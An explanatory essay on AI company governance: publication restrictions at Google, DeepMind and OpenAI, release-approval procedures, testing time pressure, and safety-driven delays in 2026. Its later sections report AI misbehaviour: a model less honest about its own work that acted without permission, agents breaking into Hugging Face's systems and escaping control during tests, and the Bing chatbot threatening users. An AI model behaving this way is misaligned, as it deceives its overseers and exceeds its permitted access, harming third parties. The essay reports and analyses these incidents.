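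Dean's scientific complaint is one that any outside reviewer might make, but a reviewer would normally ask for the missing citations, and the authors could add them. The paper had already gone through the conference's peer review, and it appeared in the proceedings in 2021, so outside experts did not consider the omissions a reason to reject it, at least in its final version. This suggests that Google's objection was not only about quality. The paper dealt with a technology that Google was building into its search engine, and a company that puts its name on a paper may reasonably want it to mention the company's efforts to fix the problem. In that case, though, Google was acting as an interested party, while Dean's email described an ordinary check of standards.

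Some outside researchers responded by refusing to review Google's papers. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), this gave them some leverage because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation, and conferences rely on volunteer reviewers.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

The Gebru dispute was about a paper that criticised a technology. By 2025, Google DeepMind was also holding back papers because they might help competitors. The Financial Times reported in April that the division had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

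*DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes a report that DeepMind's new publication rules include a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer today, as it did in 2017.

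Six months may not sound like a refusal, but in a fast field it can have the same effect. Let $h$ be the chance that another group publishes the same result in any given month, and $m$ the number of months the paper has to wait. The chance that it is still new when it comes out is:

$$P = (1-h)^m$$

Let $h$ be the chance each month that another group publishes the same result. In a slow field, where $h$ is 2 percent, a paper that waits six months has an 89 percent chance of still being new. Where $h$ is 10 percent, the chance is 53 percent, and it falls to 28 percent if the embargo makes the researchers miss an annual conference and wait a full year. By then they may have moved to another project, and the paper may never be published even though nobody at the company refused permission. The delay also makes the job worse for researchers who took it partly because they could publish.

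Some papers may never appear. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, also citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind does not allow the publication of papers that contain sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that make Gemini look worse than its competitors. Withholding such papers is a more serious breach of academic norms than the embargo. If a laboratory compares its model with a rival's in ten ways, loses five of the comparisons and publishes only the other five, the published results can all be correct and still mislead readers.

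DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with the scientists' account, because a company can publish hundreds of papers a year and still hold back the ones that matter most to its business. The scientists' account is now well over a year old, and Koray Kavukcuoglu has since taken over the division. It is unclear whether he has kept the same rules.

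### OpenAI's economists

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research, which became public in December 2025, was more about unwelcome findings than commercial secrets. The economist Tom Cunningham had left the company in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises an investigation by Wired magazine, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's unnamed sources said that at least one more member of the team had left, and that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs. They thought it preferred good news, such as a finding that its tools saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

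OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team also studied where disruption might arise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in a message to staff. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution". He argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it puts AI into the world.

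Kwon's message partly supports Cunningham. A university economist who finds that a technology destroys jobs can publish the number and leave the remedy to others. If OpenAI's economists must also offer a way to address the harm, they will take longer to publish bad news than good news, even if nobody forbids it. The reporting line matters too. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who manages OpenAI's relations with governments and the public.

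Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, had left earlier, in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's publications from so many angles that he could not publish on everything he considered important. He also thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's. His complaint is more credible because he acknowledged this and still recommended working there.

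OpenAI has published on job losses since the dispute, so the subject is not off limits. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, which cover 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. In the accompanying report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI says it wants to avoid both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. However, OpenAI published this study, and *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), under the heading "Global Affairs". Only someone who had seen the unpublished drafts could say whether the published work is representative.

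In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched an Economic Research Exchange that lets outside economists work with its data, and in August it named the first participants. In its request for proposals, OpenAI offers each project 25,000 dollars, 7,500 dollars a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a confidentiality agreement. The economists design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication with it "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context".

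An outsider could check whether a paper reveals private data, but whether it has "appropriate context" is a matter of opinion. OpenAI will probably think unfavorable findings need more context. The published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to respond and no procedure for resolving disagreements, though the final contracts may.

Other AI companies are hiring economists. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that Anthropic has hired Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Google DeepMind has hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said he hoped the companies did not want economists only to promote company views.

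### What a count of papers can show

These disputes became public because somebody left. To find out what companies publish in general, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities. The researchers found most of them by searching OpenAlex, a public database, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

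They then looked for papers on safety and reliability. About half of the collection had at least one word such as "risk", "bias" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract. This filter was loose, since almost any AI paper evaluates something, so they used a language model to check the papers that passed, and it removed about two-thirds of them. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. A language model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories from its title and abstract.

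Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. Counted this way, safety made up a larger share of the companies' research (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). But the companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. They published much less about what happens once people use the models.

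A separate keyword search showed the gap more clearly. The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8) and almost six times as many on medicine (53 against 9). On sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour, the companies published 6 papers and the universities 16. None of these papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although OpenAI staff had worried about Replika's users as early as 2020.

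Counting papers also understates the companies' influence, because their papers had 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for the universities'. Other researchers may lose more if a company holds back one of its better papers than if a typical university paper goes unpublished.

The totals are less reliable than they look. Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's website, and their data almost entirely omit a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. They also left out system cards, in which companies publish much of their testing. A language model given only an abstract will also miss a study of real users that appears only in the body of the paper.

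Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which fits the scientists' account of stricter rules. Strauss and colleagues suggest that its move into building Gemini also contributed. But output also fell noticeably at Microsoft and three of the universities, including Berkeley, and company publication rules don't apply to universities. Some of the decline must have another cause, such as changes in authors' wording or delays in adding papers to the database.

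A count of published papers also can't distinguish research that a company never did from research that it did and kept to itself. OpenAI admitted that its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update, which no database of papers would have shown. The difference determines whether a company needs to fund the research or release it.

### Secrecy as a safety measure

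Some research can do harm if it is public. A paper on how to get around a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them as well as those who repair them. Releasing a model's weights is riskier still, because a company cannot recall them once other people have copied them. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because the model ran on its own computers. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

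Openness has safety benefits too. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and they find faults that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. Secrecy helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery, so it makes most sense for a result that gives an attacker practical help, is hard to rediscover and has no defence yet.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the best-known early attempt to apply this reasoning to a language model. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. In February OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but held back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

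Many academics objected. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked for Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Others pointed out that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a known design, so anyone with enough money could copy it. Universities, however, could not check OpenAI's claims. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing.

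The copy showed that OpenAI could not have kept the model secret for long, but the delay may still have been useful. OpenAI and its partners used the time to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it, and they published the results. Because little misuse followed, nobody can tell whether the caution worked or the danger was small from the start. The critics were probably right about GPT-2, but OpenAI was right that researchers would need some procedure for more capable models.

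### Telling safety from commercial secrecy

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, it had no chatbot to protect, which made its explanation easier to believe. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, training data and training method secret, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Outsiders could not otherwise have known which reason mattered more, because a description of how to train a powerful model is useful to both rivals and criminals.

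A safety reason for withholding research is often easier to rule out than to confirm. A malicious reader can do nothing with a table showing that Gemini performs worse than a competitor, or with an estimate of how many clerks will lose their jobs. If a company holds these back, it is protecting its business or its reputation. A malicious reader could use a method for defeating safeguards, and a short delay in publishing one while the company repairs them is normal in computer security.

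Companies could also let a government institute or a vetted academic read a paper withheld as dangerous, in confidence, and report whether the stated reason for withholding it is true. This protects trade secrets equally well, so a company that refuses even this should explain why. Brundage wants to work on how companies can show that they are safe without revealing valuable or dangerous knowledge, and notes that the same difficulty has held back arms control. More simply, each company could publish how many papers it delays or refuses each year, and why.

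Companies increasingly report on their models in system cards instead of papers. A system card describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. It has advantages over a paper because it covers the product people will use and can come out on the day of the release, whereas a conference takes months to judge a paper. Peer review also doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments, and two groups of reviewers often disagree about the same paper, as the 2014 NeurIPS test showed.

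A company writes its own model card, chooses the tests and decides when the card is finished. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it took three weeks to publish a simplified six-page card, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A paper's editor can require more detail, and its reviewers can ask why something was not tested, but a model card does not go through that process. The tests OpenAI required in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, so a card that reported all of them would not have mentioned it.

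Outside testers can ask that question if a company gives them access early enough and does not control what they publish. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication, so outside researchers go through the same review as staff.

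## How a release is approved and how long testing lasts

A system card can report only the tests a company had time to run. How long testers get depends on the launch date and on whether anyone who sees a bad result can postpone it. OpenAI has published its rules for this in some detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that might help cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so some details may have changed.

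### From training to public use

The table traces a new OpenAI model from the end of training to public release. OpenAI's documents name most of the people who decide, but the last column is inferred from who does the work.

| Step | Who decides | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Employees use the model | OpenAI requires a safety review, without saying who carries it out | Researchers who trained the model |
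| Tests for dangerous capabilities and misuse | The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests | Research and safety staff |
| Outside testing | OpenAI chooses the testers and what they may see | Mostly research staff |
| Recommendation | The Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff |
| Release decision | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | Research staff know the test results, product staff the cost of waiting |
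| Limited rollout | The chief executive or a delegate | Product staff, who see how people use the model |

Employees use a new model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Employee use is a weak test of how the public will use the model. Engineers who write code with it will notice if it deletes their files, but few will ask it for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

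The main safety tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined criminal may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and says it needs them partly because it now releases models more often. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. After the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or long sessions with human experts. The framework sets no minimum time for either kind of test.

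The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments. It reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, then recommends that the company release the model, test it further or add safeguards. The group cannot stop a launch, because the chief executive or a delegate decides, and may do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leaders appoint the chair and the members to one-year terms, so a member who keeps recommending delay may not get another. The group should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

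A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information, so a researcher can find out whether the leaders overruled their advisers. But the framework covers only a few kinds of catastrophe, so it doesn't apply to a fault like the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

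OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold for serious risk, which includes incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, and to record why it accepts a risk and what could change that decision. But the company still decides what is acceptable, and the document refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a launch.

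Outside testers need OpenAI's invitation. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promises independent tests if it thinks a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a closer arrangement with four organisations, including METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each is studying.

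Critics found the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

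The terms for publication are better than those of the academic partnerships described earlier. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo Research, another of the four, on these terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors can therefore embarrass OpenAI, but its leaders still decide whether to launch.

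A company can also release a model gradually, first to volunteers, vetted customers or a small share of users. From then on, product staff learn more about the model each day than the people who tested it. The company can still withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

### The cost of one more week

Suppose a model is almost ready to launch and the safety staff ask for another week. All the figures in this example are invented. The week would cost the company 50 million dollars, mostly in lost sales, and has a 2 percent chance of revealing a serious fault that would otherwise reach the public. If $p$ is that chance, $L$ the loss that the fault would cause and $C$ the cost of the week, then waiting is cheaper when:

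$$pL > C$$

| Whose losses count | Loss from the fault | Expected saving from waiting | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1 billion | $20 million | $50 million | Release |
| Everyone's | $5 billion | $100 million | $50 million | Wait |

A product manager responsible for revenue and a safety researcher may disagree about releasing a model even if they accept the same figures and are equally cautious by temperament. They might switch opinions if they switched jobs, because they may be counting different losses. The manager may count only the company's losses, which are smaller if it releases the model. The researcher also counts strangers' losses, and the total is smaller if the company waits.

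Counting everyone's losses can also favour releasing, because users have to do without the model for a week. If the model would have been worth an extra 60 million dollars to them, the week costs 110 million in total and releasing becomes the better choice. But some of the company's lost sales may go to its rivals, in which case society loses less than the company does.

The 2 percent is a guess, and people may disagree about it too. A researcher who has seen earlier versions misbehave might put the chance at 6 percent. The expected saving to the company would then be 60 million dollars, and even a manager who cared only about the company should wait.

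A fixed date makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the company has hired a hall, invited the press and learned that a competitor will present its own model the day after. Moving the launch by a week now costs 150 million dollars. The fault is no less likely, but even the researcher who counts everyone's losses would have to go ahead, because the delay costs more than the 100 million dollars in expected losses from the fault. Whoever chose the date, perhaps before testing began, therefore made much of the release decision.

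Testing also comes last, so it loses time whenever earlier work runs late. If a schedule has eight weeks for final training and six for tests, but training takes twelve and the release date stays the same, the testers have two weeks left, even if nobody has decided that two weeks are enough.

Longer tests are not always worth the money. Suppose each week of testing costs 50 million dollars and is half as likely as the week before to reveal the fault. If the expected saving to society is 100 million dollars in the first week, it falls to 50 million in the second and 25 million in the third. The second week then breaks even, and the third costs more than it saves. A complaint that a company tested for days instead of months is incomplete without some idea of what more weeks of testing would have found.

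### Launches that left testers little time

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to a limited number of users. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Within days, users published long conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or, in one with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, said it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It said that long sessions could confuse the model and that nobody could build such a product in the laboratory alone.

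Microsoft's explanation is the usual argument for releasing early, and it is partly convincing, since few testers would have chatted with a search engine for two hours. But the company may have had an earlier warning. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Roose reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tried the new Bing on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board then heard that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft at first denied that it had used an OpenAI model in India, but later acknowledged that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 there. If the rest of Kokotajlo's account is right, Microsoft could skip the board's approval without consequences.

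OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, three people told the Washington Post that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that the team had squeezed them into a single week, and that this was enough time to complete them but not the best way to do them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

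These accounts agree more than they seem to. OpenAI ran the tests that its procedure required, but the staff who ran them had no spare time to investigate an odd result, as one would expect if the launch date was set first. None of the accounts identifies a danger that a longer test would have caught before the launch.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing. One of them, who tested GPT-4 for six months before its release, said some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. If that is typical, a test that lasts a few days will miss such capabilities.

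In CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (May 2025), Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that tests took less time because they had become more effective and efficient. A spokesperson added that the company had put more staff and computing power into testing. This explanation is plausible for automated tests, which finish sooner on more processors, but less so for human testers, who need time to think of things that nobody has tried.

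METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier OpenAI models. It wrote that it could not robustly assess their capabilities, partly because it did the work in a relatively short time and partly because it could not see the models' internal reasoning. OpenAI said it was trying out secure ways to share that reasoning. METR signed its criticism even though it needs OpenAI's cooperation to test future models, so its complaint deserves more weight than an unnamed tester's.

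A tested model may also differ from the one the public gets. CNBC noticed in the system card for o1, a 2024 model, that OpenAI had tested earlier versions for dangerous capabilities but not the final one. Heidecke said the later changes were too small to make the model much more capable, though he conceded that OpenAI should have explained this better. He may be right about capabilities, but small adjustments can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as users of GPT-4o found in April 2025.

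Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April it wrote on its blog that it tested its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities "prior to their release", and later deleted those words. A spokesperson told CNBC that a technical report and model cards were coming. Google published an incomplete card on 16 April and added the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April, more than a month after the release.

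Google may have finished the tests before 25 March and published the card late because it was slow to write them up. Readers had no way to tell, and the deletion of the four words made it harder to find out. The pressure at Google in those months came from its leadership. In February 2025 its co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to staff that the company had to speed up, trust its users more and stop building "nanny products". Brin is a computer scientist, not a product manager, and he asked researchers to test more ideas faster as well as to put fewer filters on the products. Google's spokesperson said that the company had always been committed to developing AI responsibly.

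### Staff who depend on goodwill

Most companies that use AI employ a few people, often under the title "responsible AI", to look for unfair or harmful effects in other teams' products, but have no group like OpenAI's safety advisers. Two interview studies describe what happens when these employees want a change before a launch.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with people who worked on putting ethical principles into practice at technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations centred on product launches, and they found it hard to quantify ethical problems when metrics determined everyone else's goals. They had to persuade people who did not report to them, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also took a personal risk when they raised a problem.

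Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies mostly acted on concerns about responsible AI in response to outside pressure, for example from the press. Nobody was clearly accountable for the work, and it often did not count towards promotion.

Both samples are small, and the people in them had reason to feel ignored. Product managers might describe the same meetings differently. The interviews also took place before most of these companies sold large language models, and neither study measured whether objections changed a launch date. Still, the complaint about numbers matches the experience of the GPT-4o testers in 2025. OpenAI's framework gives safety staff a required report and a place in the schedule, which many of the interviewees lacked, but safety staff still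 have to persuade someone else, as the interviewees did.

### Decisions to wait in 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that tests of a model called Astra over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It had a written threshold and a result that might exceed it, and it told the public the next day. In April 2025, by contrast, itacted on its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after several days of public complaints.

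OpenAI then slowed its model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the slowdown to the test results for Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

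OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. Before the launch, it said that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety precautions added 20 percent to the computing power needed during development.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards strong enough for such a model. It may have met that condition in the four weeks between the warning and the launch, but OpenAI wrote the framework, was rewriting it at the time, and decided for itself whether it had met the condition.

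On 28 September OpenAI went further and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

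In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the conflict between these results: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The persistence that made the model useful also made it more likely to exceed its instructions. A product manager could have cited that usefulness to argue for the launch.

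Reports differ on how final the decision was. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on making later models safer. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of "holding back" when it needed more time, which fits either account.

OpenAI had other models to sell in the meantime. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Astra came out earlier that month, two more GPT-6 models followed the week before the decision, and a spokesperson promised others soon. Customers could keep using a model that was only slightly older, so OpenAI lost less by waiting than a company whose best product depended on the launch would have.

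Meta also reported a delay. In September 2026, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the company had postponed a model from its Muse series because of safety and security concerns. He is Meta's chief executive and was arguing at the time that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so his account is thin evidence of how the company reached the decision.

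### What made it possible to wait

Test results mattered most in the decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The invented company above had to decide whether to look for a fault that was probably not there, whereas OpenAI had already found two. If a launch has a 50 percent chance of losing the company a billion dollars, a week's delay that prevents the loss is worth 500 million dollars and costs 50 million. OpenAI's leaders could have chosen the delay without becoming more concerned about strangers. The decision does suggest that the company now tests for honesty and for obeying limits, and takes bad scores seriously.

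The summer's incidents also meant that a further accident would have cost a company more, because customers and politicians were watching. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. If a company's own loss from a serious fault rises from one billion dollars to three billion, a 2 percent chance of finding the fault is worth 60 million dollars instead of 20 million, and the company that would have released its model now waits. This fits what Rakova, Yang and colleagues had found five years earlier about outside pressure. There is also direct evidence from August, when OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident as a reason.

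After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came during this pause. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. A full "safety case", as in aviation, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

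Regulators probably mattered less to the timing, since no report mentions an official ordering or requesting either delay. But Californian and European law already required OpenAI to publish its safety rules, and the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement came a day before technology executives met President Trump at the White House, when a cautious decision made a good impression.

California sued later, on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the Hugging Face attack to an internal culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own policies, and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests. These are the plaintiff's claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues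 OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The complaint is consistent with the shelved release, because a company can be strict about what it sells while being careless about what it runs in its own laboratory.

The attack on Hugging Face took place during testing, so even a perfect release procedure would not have prevented it. A year earlier, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had told CNBC that tests before release were no longer enough and that developers had to be vigilant before and during training. OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. By its own account, it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. Researchers therefore now face the kind of approval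 that product staff have long had to wait for.

Employees raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reports do not say who they were, how hard they had to push, or whether product managers objected. Jain, who ran safety systems, defended the decision in public, which could mean either that the safety team won an argument or that leaders had already made up their minds.

The cost of waiting also depends on what rivals do. Much of the 50 million dollars in the example comes from losing customers to competitors. If the competitors also wait and the cost falls to 15 million, the expected saving of 20 million justifies a week's delay even for a company that counts only its own losses. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both called for a slower pace across the industry in September 2026. Such calls may come from concern about the dangers, and one would also expect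 them from a company that wants to wait but not alone.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would, on its own, delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, that Amodei spoke of "costly delays", and that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

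Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so investors could respond at once. The share price rose by 15.9 percent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence of why people bought, and any losses from delaying products would take longer to appear. Still, the rise is a counterexample for anyone inside an AI company who argues that investors will punish caution. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

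## Cases in which the expected roles are reversed

In most of the disputes described so far, safety researchers wanted more time than their company gave them. At Google, by contrast, the people who built a chatbot spent years asking to release it while executives refused. In 2022, a research team at Meta put a model online without pressure from a product team. In 2026, several companies' models did damage during tests, before anyone had decided to release them.

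### Google's Meena and LaMDA

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, started building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked people whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" usually makes sense but is rarely specific. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two questions, 23 points above earlier chatbots and 7 points below humans. The score did not measure truth or safety, so a chatbot could get full marks for an invented medical fact if it was on topic.

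Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, says that De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, asked Google to let outside researchers use Meena. They also tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the team would have settled for a limited release like GPT-2's. He said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

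Nemade was also an author of the Meena paper, so the researchers and their product manager were on the same side.

Google kept investing in the chatbot. Shazeer joined the project, the team gave the model more data and compute, and it became LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai presented two recorded conversations with LaMDA, in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021.

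Google does not deny the refusals. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had kept it from wider release for various reasons. He said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

### Safety, reputation and search advertising

Current and former employees told the Journal that executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Google would be the source of a chatbot's false or offensive answers, whereas its search engine mostly points to other people's pages. At a meeting in December 2022, executives acknowledged to staff that releasing LaMDA and similar models too quickly could damage the company's reputation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI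 Chatbots* (2022). Shazeer later gave a similar explanation, saying he thought large companies weighed the risk of launching something that could say anything against the potential gain.

Concern for safety and concern for reputation are hard to separate, because a chatbot that harms its users also embarrasses the company. But concern for reputation more easily explains the refusal to give outside researchers access. A rude chatbot would have posed little danger to a few dozen specialists. They might have found faults that Google's reviewers had missed, but they might also have published them.

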